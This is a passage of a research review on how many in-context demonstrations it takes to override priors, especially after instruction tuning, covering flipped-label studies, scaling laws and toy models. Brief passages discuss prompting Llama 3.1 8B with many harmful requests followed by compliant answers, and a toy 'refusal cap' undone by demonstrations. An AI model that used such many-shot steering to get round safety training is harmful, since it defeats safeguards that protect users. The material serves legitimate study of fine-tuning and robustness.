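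With eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the demonstrations more often than the instruct version on four of the five two-label tasks. The widest gap was on ETHOS, a hate-speech data set, where 65.4% of the base model's answers matched the flipped labels, against 46.3% of the instruct model's. The exception was MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. The instruct model had lower accuracy on the true labels there, but it also scored worse than the base model with correct demonstrations, so it may not have learned the flip. Overall, these results agree with the PaLM comparison that instruction tuning made flipping harder, at least with a small, fixed number of demonstrations.

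### Learning curves up to the input limit

Kossen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a stall, because they measured whole learning curves. They tested ten models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, at every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. The context window was 2,048 tokens for LLaMA and Falcon and 4,096 for LLaMA-2, so the longest prompts held 13 to 140 demonstrations, depending on the model and text length.

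Kossen and colleagues found that demonstrations with flipped labels raised accuracy on those labels above guessing, but the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and 0.69 when it splits it evenly between two. Entropy levelled off at a higher value for flipped labels than for ordinary ones, with arbitrary labels in between. They concluded that pretraining leaves a permanent preference that demonstrations cannot overcome.

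Their full results show a more mixed picture. For the three LLaMA-2 models, the accuracy lost by flipping the labels, at the largest number of demonstrations, was as follows:

| Task | Demonstrations | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 140 | 34 points | 14 | 2 |
| Subjectivity | 79 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate Speech | 76 | 26 | 18 | 0 |
| Financial Phrasebank (3 labels) | 73 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
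| AG News (4 labels) | 45 | 47 | 37 | 51 |

On the first three tasks, the largest model was almost as accurate with flipped labels as with ordinary ones, so judging by its answers, it had overridden its prior. It was less certain with flipped labels, though, with entropy between 0.10 and 0.26 higher. The large losses were on AG News, where the labels were rotated rather than swapped, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business" and so on. A rotation is probably harder to learn than a swap because the model must track four new pairings. AG News articles are also so long that only 45 fitted in the prompt.

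The claim of a permanent effect is better supported for confidence than for accuracy, but even for confidence it extrapolates from curves that ended at 140 demonstrations or fewer, where very slow improvement is hard to distinguish from none. Other experiments also give reason for caution. The instruction-tuned model that Bigelow and colleagues tested eventually adopted flipped sentiment labels, and every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* learned flipped tasks to some degree, including the non-transformer models.

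Another experiment by Kossen and colleagues is evidence that the prior holds models back. They made a new task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, which no model could have seen in training, and asked models to identify who wrote each message. Almost all the models learned to do better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two names, the LLaMA-2 models' accuracy stayed about the same. The difficulty with swapped labels therefore comes from the model's existing associations between labels and inputs, not from the swap itself.

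The researchers also put the test review itself, with its flipped label, among ten demonstrations. One copy raised accuracy, and four copies made it perfect whether the labels were ordinary, arbitrary or flipped. Demonstrations can evidently fully override the prior when the model only has to copy an answer, but the model has difficulty applying the flipped rule to a review that isn't in the prompt.

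Kossen and colleagues found that telling models about flipped labels could improve accuracy when there were few demonstrations, but gave no advantage when there were many. They tried three instructions above the demonstrations: one stated that negative meant positive and the reverse, one asked the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and one asked it to flip the meaning of every answer. With all three, accuracy still levelled off below what the models reached with ordinary labels. The benefit was clearest for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B on SST-2, and surprisingly weak for LLaMA-2-70B. The researchers doubted that a better instruction would solve the problem for these models, but suspected that a more capable model might reverse all its answers on instruction alone. The experiments did not include any model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they provide little evidence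 of how well today's chat models can follow such an instruction.

### Falcon before and after instruction tuning

We can't infer what fine-tuning adds from a permanent preference left by pretraining. Falcon is the only family that Kossen and colleagues tested both with and without instruction tuning, at 7 and 40 billion parameters. This table shows how much worse each base model performs when the labels are flipped, followed by the same figure for its instruct version. It omits four sentence-pair tasks on which the smaller models struggled to beat guessing even with ordinary labels.

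| Task | 7B: added entropy | 7B: accuracy lost | 40B: added entropy | 40B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 49 → 63 points | 0.39 → 0.48 | 15 → 29 points |
| Subjectivity | 0.12 → 0.07 | 39 → 46 | 0.23 → 0.16 | 17 → 30 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 0.02 → 0.33 | 34 → 48 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 36 → 45 |
| Hate Speech | 0.06 → 0.05 | 20 → 42 | 0.19 → 0.31 | 20 → 53 |
| AG News | 0.52 → 0.22 | 63 → 71 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 58 → 49 |

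The results for entropy, the measure the paper emphasizes, are inconclusive. The entropy gap between ordinary and flipped labels widened in six of the ten comparisons and narrowed in four. But the gaps in accuracy and in log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gives to the demonstrated label, each widened in nine.

Entropy does not capture this because it measures how certain a model is, whether or not it is right. On AG News, tuning reduced the 7B model's added entropy from 0.52 to 0.22 but increased its log-likelihood gap from 1.38 to 2.29. The instruct model was apparently giving the wrong answer with more confidence, although the drop in entropy alone would suggest that flipped labels had become easier.

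The Falcon results therefore fit those from PaLM and LLaMA better than the entropy figures suggest, though the size of the effect is still in some doubt. The standard errors on the accuracy gaps are between 4 and 8 points, so several of the changes could be noise. A gap can also widen because tuning improves performance on ordinary labels. The prompts were also short, with 25 to 67 demonstrations on these tasks, so the results would look the same whether the tuned model needed more demonstrations or could never be overridden.

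### Whether the labels matter at all

A more radical claim is that models mostly ignore which label goes with which input. If so, flipping the labels should have little effect, however many demonstrations the prompt contains, and overrides would be close to impossible.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts of 16 demonstrations with random labels. They tested six models, each with two methods of scoring the answers, on 26 data sets. Performance usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points and remained better than with no demonstrations. They argued that the demonstrations helped by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

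The smallest drop, 0.1 to 0.9 points, was in MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to learn from demonstrations. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encouraged the model to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels and rely on simpler cues. GPT-2 models without this training are too weak a comparison to confirm this, because they often did no better than guessing.

The random-label result is weaker evidence against overrides than it seems, because random labels don't define a competing task. Even a model that used every label would keep giving ordinary answers if it had a strong prior for them. Min and colleagues came closer to testing an override when they made every label wrong. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, then lost nearly 10 points on classification, but MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement it had gained from correct demonstrations.

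Later work qualified the claim. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied considerably with the experimental set-up, and that the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model were two of the main causes. Kossen and colleagues then repeated the random-label test over their full learning curves. At the longest prompts, random labels made LLaMA-2-70B do worse on all nine tasks and lowered its accuracy on SST-2 by 34.8 points.

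Several features of the earlier study may explain the disagreement. It used only 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm as prompts get longer. It measured accuracy but not probabilities, and all but one of its models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Some of its models also performed so close to chance that their accuracy could not fall much. Even in LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy on SST-2 held fairly steady until about 60% of the labels were randomized. But a random label on a two-label task is right about half the time, so around 70% of the labels in that prompt were still correct.

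The retest also bears on fine-tuning, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Across the five tasks in the Falcon table, random labels reduced accuracy less in the instruct models than in the base models in nine of ten comparisons. On SST-2, for example, the 40B base model lost 20.2 points and its instruct version lost 6.8. Flipped labels, however, reduced accuracy more in the instruct models. Both results are what one would expect if tuning makes a model rely more on the meaning of labels and less on how the prompt pairs them with inputs.

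In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) reproduced the finding that random labels have little effect, but found that giving every demonstration the same label sharply reduced accuracy. The models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0% with eight "cat" labels and 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label.

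Liu also used a mixture of five nonsense labels. Four models then put 42–67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against Bayesian accounts, arguing that varied nonsense labels should give the model no information about the task. This seems hasty, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next label will also be nonsense, and a Bayesian learner should predict this.

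The finding matters for overrides because it shows how easily small base models abandon a sensible answer. A 1-billion-parameter model did so after eight demonstrations, but it only had to learn which words appear as labels, which is much simpler than learning to reverse a rule. Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness when Liu gave them plain prompts, and their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced demonstrations. Chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though its effect varied between model families. Even when models stall on learning a pairing that contradicts the prior, they still learn the label words.

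### The greater weight of recent demonstrations

If models do use the pairings, something else must limit the demonstrations' combined effect. One possibility is that models give less weight to demonstrations further from the query. Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the rule partway through a prompt. One version had ordinary labels followed by flipped ones, another had the flipped labels first, and a third alternated between them. By the end, each prompt had equal numbers of both, so a learner that weighted all demonstrations equally should have made the same predictions in all three cases.

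Across almost all tasks, the models favoured whichever rule they had seen last. LLaMA-2-70B showed little sign of this on Hate Speech at first, but the order of the rules made a significant difference when the rule changed after 30 demonstrations. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) supports the finding with theory and experiments on sequences of tasks. Earlier tasks suffered more from later ones, as its theory predicts if attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, gives less weight to more distant tokens.

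When all the demonstrations show the same flipped rule, giving more weight to recent ones doesn't bias the model against that rule. It could still limit the total evidence, because earlier demonstrations would lose weight, as old coin flips did in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

Readers of the scores can also mistake the effects of recency for the influence of the prior. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) tested models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters on tasks such as matching names to sports or countries to capitals. The models handled arbitrary pairings easily but often failed when demonstrations contradicted known facts. Kim classified 72.7% of these failures as copying from recent demonstrations and none as the model giving the answer its prior favoured.

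A test with two flipped labels can't show whether a wrong answer came from the prior or from repeating the last label in the prompt, because both produce the same answer. A model that always repeated the last label would score about 50%, and a researcher could easily conclude that its prior and the demonstrations were evenly matched. This might explain some of the near-chance results in Flan-PaLM and the smaller open models. Kim's tasks differ too much from sentiment classification for the 72.7% figure to carry over, but researchers could check for this problem by recording how often wrong answers repeat the last label.

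Models have some protection against simple copying. Gao and Gao traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters answer prompts with up to twelve demonstrations. A large group of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) finds demonstrations whose class matches the query and copies their labels. About two dozen other heads counteract the most recent label. Disabling these heads biased the models towards that label.

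The same study may provide the best mechanical reason to expect a ceiling on the effect of demonstrations. Each head that copies labels gave a roughly fixed total amount of attention to matching demonstrations, so adding more of them reduced the attention each one received. If that held for longer prompts, the copied evidence would stop growing, while the influence of word meaning, which Gao and Gao found to lie outside this mechanism, would not weaken.

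After twelve flipped demonstrations, the margins for Qwen3-4B correspond to a probability of about 59% for the demonstrated label in the base model and 63% in the instruction-tuned one. If the pull of the demonstrations and the pull of the prior both stayed the same after that, a thousand more demonstrations would leave these probabilities about the same. However, this is a projection from short prompts. Even with a fixed amount of attention, more demonstrations could help the model distinguish the classes, so that each head picks out the right labels more reliably, or increase the influence of heads that contributed little before.

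## The view that strong fine-tuning damages learning from demonstrations

The limit suggested by Gao and Gao's attention measurements would come from how a model processes its prompt, so it could exist even in a base model. Strong fine-tuning on ordinary sentiment might create a separate limit by making the model worse at labelling reviews the other way round, or at using demonstrations for any task. In that case, even enough demonstrations to make it almost certain that the task is flipped might not reliably produce flipped labels.

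### A shifted prior and a lowered ceiling

In the scaling law from Arora and colleagues, the ceiling is P₊, the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own answers, provided P₊ is larger than P₋, the probability that the rival task gives to those answers. The prior affects how many demonstrations it takes to reach the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

The table shows the probability of the demonstrated answer when P₋ is 0.2 and each demonstration counts as one full update.

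| Demonstrations | Before tuning (prior 0.5, P₊ 0.8) | Prior lowered to 0.01 | P₊ lowered to 0.5 | Both lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Eight demonstrations are enough to offset the lower prior, but no number of demonstrations can offset the lower P₊. In the fourth column, after eight demonstrations, the model gives the demonstrated task a probability of 99.9% but the demonstrated answer only 50%.

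A fall in P₊ also weakens the evidence from each demonstration, in this example from 1.39 to 0.92, so outweighing a 1-in-100 prior takes six demonstrations instead of four. A fall in K, the efficiency of in-context learning, is less serious because it slows learning without lowering the ceiling.

### Small models tuned on one process

Arora and colleagues looked for both kinds of change by fine-tuning their small models of artificial sequences on only one of the five hidden Markov models. The amount of tuning data was 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of what the model would see in five passes through the pretraining data. For each amount, they gave the tuned model demonstrations from each of the five hidden Markov models and refitted the scaling law.

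The fitted prior abruptly became concentrated on the favoured process once the dose passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Larger doses also lowered P₊, here the probability of the correct token, for the four disfavoured processes. A heavily tuned model was therefore worse at predicting those processes, even when the prompt had made clear which one was involved. This is to be expected, because the training data gave the model no reason to preserve whatever it used to predict them.

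The evidence that larger models are better protected is weak. When the researchers pretrained every model for the same number of steps, tuning changed P₊ much faster in the small models. When they instead gave every size the same amount of computation, most of the difference disappeared, and P₊ changed at roughly the same dose in all of them. They attributed the earlier result to the small models being undertrained.

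They also tried DPO, with doses from 0.1% to 10%. Each training pair had a preferred sequence from the favoured process and a rejected sequence from one of the others. DPO lowered P₊ for all five processes, including the favoured one.

That is less strange than it sounds, because the DPO loss depends only on a difference:

margin = log(preferred now / preferred at start) − log(rejected now / rejected at start)

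Suppose DPO training halves the probability of the preferred sequence and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. The margin is −0.69 + 2.30 = 1.61, so the loss improves even though both sequences are less likely. The lost probability has to go to sequences that neither process would normally produce. In the smaller of the undertrained models, DPO made the favoured process collapse completely. A low ceiling for the disfavoured task after DPO is therefore not good evidence of a strong preference for the favoured task, which may have a low ceiling too.

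The fitted values become less reliable with more supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the five model sizes, the error of the Bayesian law rose from 0.034 at the smallest listed amount to 0.111 at the largest, and the other laws did about as badly. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the error is a fraction of the average probability, which falls as the model gets worse. The finding that P₊ fell is probably still safe, because P₊ is the height of the learning curve where it has flattened out. The prior and P₋ can never be observed directly.

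These results seem to conflict with the researchers' summary that instruction tuning changes only the prior. They also conclude that fine-tuning harms knowledge of disfavoured distributions. These claims can both be true if real instruction tuning is light enough to change only the prior, while stronger fine-tuning also harms that knowledge.

Even so, one of their results for a real model looks like a lowered ceiling. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts made of requests that safety-trained models should refuse, each followed by a compliant answer beginning "Here is how", and measured the probability of that opening. The fitted P₊ was 0.85 for the Base model and 0.39 for Instruct, whereas on all the other tests it was higher for Instruct. If the fit is right, the Instruct model could assign probability 1 to the prompt calling for compliance and still begin its answer with "Here is how" less than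 half the time.

This number may not be very reliable, because the law fitted the Instruct model's refusal curve poorly, with an error of 0.19, compared with about 0.02 for the personas. The score also counts only one opening phrase as compliance, so an Instruct model that complied but began with "Sure" or a numbered list would count as not complying. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in wording.

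### How tuning can switch off the use of demonstrations

In the artificial-sequence experiments, fine-tuning made models worse at particular tasks. It could also damage a model's general ability to learn a task from a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

The tasks are linear regressions. Each demonstration pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with an output y = θ·x plus noise, where the coefficients θ define the task. The model reads n demonstrations and predicts y for a new x. It has one layer of linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one.

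Two matrices determine its predictions. The query–key matrix sets how strongly each demonstration counts for the new input, and the value matrix sets what each demonstration contributes. Pretraining on randomly drawn tasks gives roughly this rule:

prediction = average over demonstrations of yᵢ × (similarity between xᵢ and x)

Demonstrations with inputs similar to the new one move the prediction towards their outputs, and demonstrations with opposite inputs move it the other way. The model predicts zero when it has no demonstrations, and with enough of them the average converges to θ·x for any θ.

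Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the model on one target task, θ₀, using prompts without demonstrations (a zero-shot loss). When tuning can change every parameter, the best solution they derive stores θ₀ in the value matrix and removes the part of the query–key matrix that compares inputs, so everything in the prompt gets the same weight. If the prompt contains only the new input, the model correctly predicts θ₀·x. If it also contains demonstrations, the model averages the correct answer with contributions from unrelated inputs. These contributions cancel each other out, so the prediction shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows.

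Tuning only the value matrix avoids most of this damage, because it leaves the comparison between inputs intact. The table gives the results of their formulas for d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal variance of 1. The lowest possible error is 0.1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.1.

| Training | Target task, no demonstrations | Target task, unlimited demonstrations | Opposite task, unlimited demonstrations |
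|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All parameters, zero-shot loss | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot losses | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The opposite task, −θ₀, reverses the sign of every output, which makes it the regression version of flipped labels. With no demonstrations, the fully tuned model predicts the reverse of the right answer on this task, and its error is 4.1. The error falls to 1.1 as demonstrations are added. Demonstrations of any task would eventually have the same effect, because the model no longer uses the relation between inputs and outputs. An apparent partial override can therefore come from dilution alone, and a control with demonstrations of an unrelated task would reveal this.

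Value-only tuning also causes a small permanent error. It adds a weak copy of the target task, θ₀/(d + 4), to every prediction, and this addition stays the same size however long the prompt gets, whereas a Bayesian prior would fade. The error is only 0.012 in this example and shrinks as d grows, but this is a clear case of tuning that applies in full to every prediction, as the stalling view requires.

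The obvious remedy is to include demonstrations of the target task in the tuning prompts, which adds a few-shot loss. This removes the leftover error on the target task by reducing the contribution of the demonstrations to compensate for the copy of the task already built into the model. That reduction is wrong for other tasks, and the resulting excess error grows with (1 − ρ)², where ρ measures the similarity between the other task and the target, from −1 to 1. For tasks of equal strength, the excess error is four times as large for the opposite task (ρ = −1) as for an unrelated one (ρ = 0). Tuning with demonstrations can therefore make the tuned task harder to reverse if the demonstrations all match that task.

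Lee and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on 20 demonstrations, and the models closely matched the formulas. Language models have many layers, and their developers don't train them to the exact optimum of a zero-shot loss, so the theory is at best a guide to what could go wrong. Lee and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, and tested performance with no demonstrations and with seven.

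| Matrices tuned | Humanities, 0 → 7 demonstrations | Science and maths, 0 → 7 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% → 70.1% | 70.7% → 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% → 66.1% | 68.3% → 66.7% |
| Value only | 70.2% → 67.8% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6% → 68.4% | 52.3% → 65.3% |
| Key only | 66.4% → 69.1% | 70.8% → 74.1% |

Before tuning, seven demonstrations raised humanities accuracy by 6.5 points. After tuning on all three matrices, they lowered it by 3.2 points, as the theory predicts. The evidence for tuning only the value matrix is much weaker. Demonstrations still lowered humanities accuracy by 2.5 points in that model, and they still helped in the model with only its key matrix tuned, although the theory attributes the damage to the query–key part. Key-only tuning also improved accuracy without demonstrations less, so there was less improvement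 for demonstrations to interfere with. As predicted, the few-shot loss reduced seven-shot accuracy in science and maths, to 65.3%.

The test set had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so gaps of two or three points could easily come from the choice of questions. The experiment is some evidence that tuning can make demonstrations unhelpful. But the demonstrations agreed with the tuned task, so the experiment doesn't show how hard that task would be to override.

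### A tuned limit that demonstrations undo

A polynomial experiment comes closer to an override, and it gives the opposite impression. In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) pretrained small transformers for 3 million steps to read points on a random polynomial curve of degree up to 11 and predict its height at a new position. They then fine-tuned a model for 150,000 steps to cap its predictions at 0.5, giving the true height below that level and 0.5 above it. The training loss included a penalty, with a weight of 100, on predictions over the cap. They intended the cap as a toy version of training a model to refuse.

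Next they filled the prompt with uncapped points and asked for the height at a position where the uncapped curve was above 0.5. The more points the prompt contained, the more likely the model was to give an uncapped answer. Demonstrations brought back the old behaviour even after fairly long tuning against it, as we would expect if tuning had mainly shifted the prior.

The kind of task may explain why, since a model has to work out a curve from the points in its prompt before it can cap the curve correctly. The tuning therefore kept exercising the skill that the uncapped task needs. The zero-shot tuning that Lee and colleagues analyse never exercises the use of demonstrations, and tuning on one hidden Markov model never exercises the other four. If so, the damage depends less on how strongly tuning favours a task than on whether it keeps exercising the abilities that the alternative task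 needs. This is a conjecture from three very different toy settings, but varying the tuning data while holding the amount of tuning fixed would test it.

The polynomial result doesn't rule out some damage. The rising rate of uncapped answers shows that the prior's influence weakened, but only a comparison with the untuned model at the same prompt lengths would show whether fine-tuning had lowered the best performance the model could reach from demonstrations. The model also may not have returned to its old task. In a separate test, Wilcoxson and colleagues gave capped points to a model that had never seen a cap. It learned to apply the cap where the prompt supplied nearby points, but could revert to uncapped predictions where it didn't, especially near the edges. The tuned model may likewise have been following nearby uncapped points.

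### Language models tuned towards one side of a value

The largest losses come from much larger models, in an experiment that used instructions instead of demonstrations. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. For each model and dimension, the researchers trained one copy towards each side, using 1,417 questions in all, and tested on 1,536 others. The test set included every question about work and family, so neither topic appeared in training.

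The study measured which side the model chose by default, whether it followed an instruction to answer from a given side, and whether it could recognize which answer expressed that side. On the last two measures, a question counted as a success only if the model got both sides right. These are the averages across Llama-3.1's twelve tuned copies, including a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

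| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | Before tuning | After one-sided tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Stronger fine-tuning caused larger declines in both following and recognition. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers varied how closely training kept the model to its starting point. Both measures stayed above 80% under the tightest setting and fell below 25% under the loosest. The declines were about as large on work and family questions as on the topics used in training, so the models hadn't just memorized answers to particular questions.

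Dierking and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might not follow an instruction. It might be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or it might be able to tell but give the trained answer anyway. In most cases where the model didn't follow the instruction, it also failed to recognize the answer called for, which suggests the first reason. If so, tuning damaged an ability that the model would also need to learn from demonstrations, because a model that can't tell collectivist answers from individualist ones would have trouble inferring from examples which kind to give.

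The recognition scores may overstate the damage, though. A model that guessed independently for each side would get both right about a quarter of the time, while one that always picked the trained side's answer would never get both right. The tuned model's score of 11% is closer to the second pattern, so its tendency to choose one answer may have carried over to a question about what the answers mean. Recognition also can't be a strict requirement for following instructions, since the original Llama-3.1 followed both sides on more questions than it recognized.

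The two abilities moved in opposite directions in a smaller experiment with political survey questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority opinions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. The share of questions on which the model followed both sides fell from 46% to 31%, while the share on which it recognized both rose from 13% to 33%.

The loss was also much smaller when the models wrote freely. A language model rated Llama-3.1's answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When the instructions asked for the side opposed by training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The tuned models could still argue for that side, even though they almost never chose it from two options. All the training had been in multiple-choice form, and the habit seems to have been strongest there, so an experiment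 with multiple-choice demonstrations would test a tuned model in the format where it is least flexible.

The recovery in the last column is evidence against permanent loss. The further training contained no instructions to answer from either side, yet both abilities passed 90% on held-out questions after a small number of updates, and the trained default mostly remained. So little training seems unlikely to have taught the opposing values from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that similar wording in the two kinds of prompt may explain some of the improvement, and many of the retrained models put little probability on the answer letters used for scoring. But among the five copies that still put at least half their probability on those letters, the average for following both sides was also 95%.

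This result bears only indirectly on whether demonstrations can override a shifted prior, for two reasons. First, an instruction names the side the model should take, while demonstrations leave the model to infer it but can supply far more evidence than one sentence. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, does use examples, and found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions. Second, recovery through training differs from recovery through a prompt. In the linear-attention model, more training could rebuild the erased comparison between inputs, but no number of demonstrations could. The tuned Llama-3.1 might similarly retain its knowledge of the opposing side but have no prompt that reliably brings it out in a multiple-choice answer. Giving those same tuned copies a few hundred opposing answers as demonstrations, before any repair, would test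 this directly.

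## Whether the learning curve levels off or is cut short

If a tuned model still gives its old answers at the end of an experiment, that result is consistent with all three views, because the researchers may have stopped too soon. Most flipped-label tests ended between 8 and 140 demonstrations, and many of their learning curves could therefore have been cut short.

### How slow growth can look like failure

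Suppose fine-tuning has left the flipped task with log-odds of −6, a probability of about 1 in 400. Suppose the evidence for it then grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations, N, as it can in the sigmoidal curve model. The log-odds after N demonstrations are −6 + √N, which has no upper limit, but the flipped task's probability is only 0.04 after 8 demonstrations and 0.12 after 16. It reaches 0.5 at 36 and 0.995 at 128. A researcher who stopped at 16 and looked only at the most probable answer might see no sign of an override.

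A second hypothetical model has the same prior but gives less weight to older demonstrations. Each demonstration adds about 0.50 to the log-odds, but it also multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.896. (Gupta and colleagues found a similar decay in Llama 3.1 8B.) If the prior never fades, the log-odds can't rise above −1.17.

| Demonstrations | Probability if evidence grows as √N | Probability if old demonstrations fade |
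|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.995 | 0.24 |

The first of these models will switch tasks completely and the second never will, but no test at 8 or 16 demonstrations could tell them apart. Doubling from 16 to 32 demonstrations separates them, raising the log-odds by 1.66 in the first model and 0.69 in the second. Doubling again to 64 adds another 2.34 and 0.14. Each doubling adds more than the one before if evidence grows as a power of N, but eventually adds almost nothing if the evidence has a limit.

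### Two tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Krishna Kumar and Bigelow et al. both gave flipped labels to the same model but came to opposite conclusions. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight demonstrations, at which point 51.6% of answers matched the flipped label on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, about the same share as on SST-2. Bigelow et al. found that the model did adopt flipped labels, though more slowly than it adopted the personas.

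Bigelow and colleagues rotated the three labels (positive, neutral and negative) of sentences from Financial Phrasebank. They presumably used 0 to 128 demonstrations, the range they give for their persona tests, since they give no separate range for this test. The learning curve has the usual S shape, but they show its final level only in a plot and don't report the number.

They do report a correlation of 0.96 between their model's predictions and the results on held-out data. That is good evidence for the shape of the curve and much weaker evidence that it has no ceiling. As in the persona tests, the held-out data were steering strengths, so they didn't test whether results from short prompts predict those from longer ones. Their formula also has evidence growing without limit. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be perfect if every real value were 80% of the predicted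 one and the curve levelled off at 80% instead of 100%.

Differences in the tasks limit the comparison. Guessing gives 50% on SST-2 but 33% on the financial sentences, and a rotation is probably harder to learn than a swap, as Krishna Kumar's results suggest. After eight demonstrations, 23.8% of answers matched the rotated label on SNLI, a three-label task like MNLI, and 20.8% did on the four-label AG News, both below the rate expected from guessing. The two studies may therefore not disagree at eight demonstrations.

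The two studies also used different measures and setups. Krishna Kumar counted the model's answers, leaving out any that matched no label, while Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability of the demonstrated label, which can rise well before the answers change. Krishna Kumar kept an instruction naming the ordinary task above the demonstrations and capped prompts at 2,048 tokens, which might not hold eight long IMDB reviews. Bigelow and colleagues presented the demonstrations as a chat and stored the model's weights at a reduced precision of 4 bits.

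On SST-2 in the shorter study, the log-odds of an answer matching the flipped label rose by 0.69 between one and two demonstrations, 0.39 between two and four, and 0.89 between four and eight. The curve does not appear to have been near its ceiling, where gains should shrink. The last doubling also added more than the previous one in three of the other seven models (the base LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B), but less in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. With only four points per model, either pattern could be noise.

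The most likely interpretation is that Krishna Kumar measured the early part of a curve that would have kept rising, but joining a curve from a two-label task to one from a three-label task cannot confirm this. Extending the SST-2 prompts to 128 demonstrations, with everything else unchanged, would test it directly.

### Images that contradict what a model expects

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, often answer "2" when shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations could correct such errors. The demonstrations were other images with the right answers, and included both ordinary and counterfactual images where possible. The questions covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the relative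 positions of objects.

The experiment used up to 32 demonstrations and versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. From 0 to 16 demonstrations, accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 27.2 points in the largest model and 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. On ordinary images, it rose by only 2.9 points in the largest model and fell by 1.6 in the other. This suggests the demonstrations did more than teach the answer format, which should have improved accuracy on both kinds of image. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, so even this experiment ended before their curves flattened.

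Smaller models gained less, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference, which suggests that they barely used how inputs were paired with labels. The 8-billion-parameter model got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in counterfactual images. Someone who tested only that model might reasonably conclude that demonstrations can't overcome the prior.

Wang and colleagues also found a plateau unrelated to a prior. Demonstrations helped less when the animal had four or five legs, which are harder to count. The researchers then replaced the animals with plain shapes, 8 to 16 per image, and asked the model to count them. Demonstrations still didn't reliably help, even with no animal prior to overcome, and for some counts they lowered accuracy. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, even when its prior has lost all influence.

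The override in this study is milder than a label flip. The demonstrations require the model to answer from the image, as the question already does, whereas flipped labels require it to use a word against its meaning. The study also doesn't compare base and tuned models. It shows that 16 demonstrations can be too few to reach the top of a learning curve, but not that the same models would eventually adopt flipped labels.

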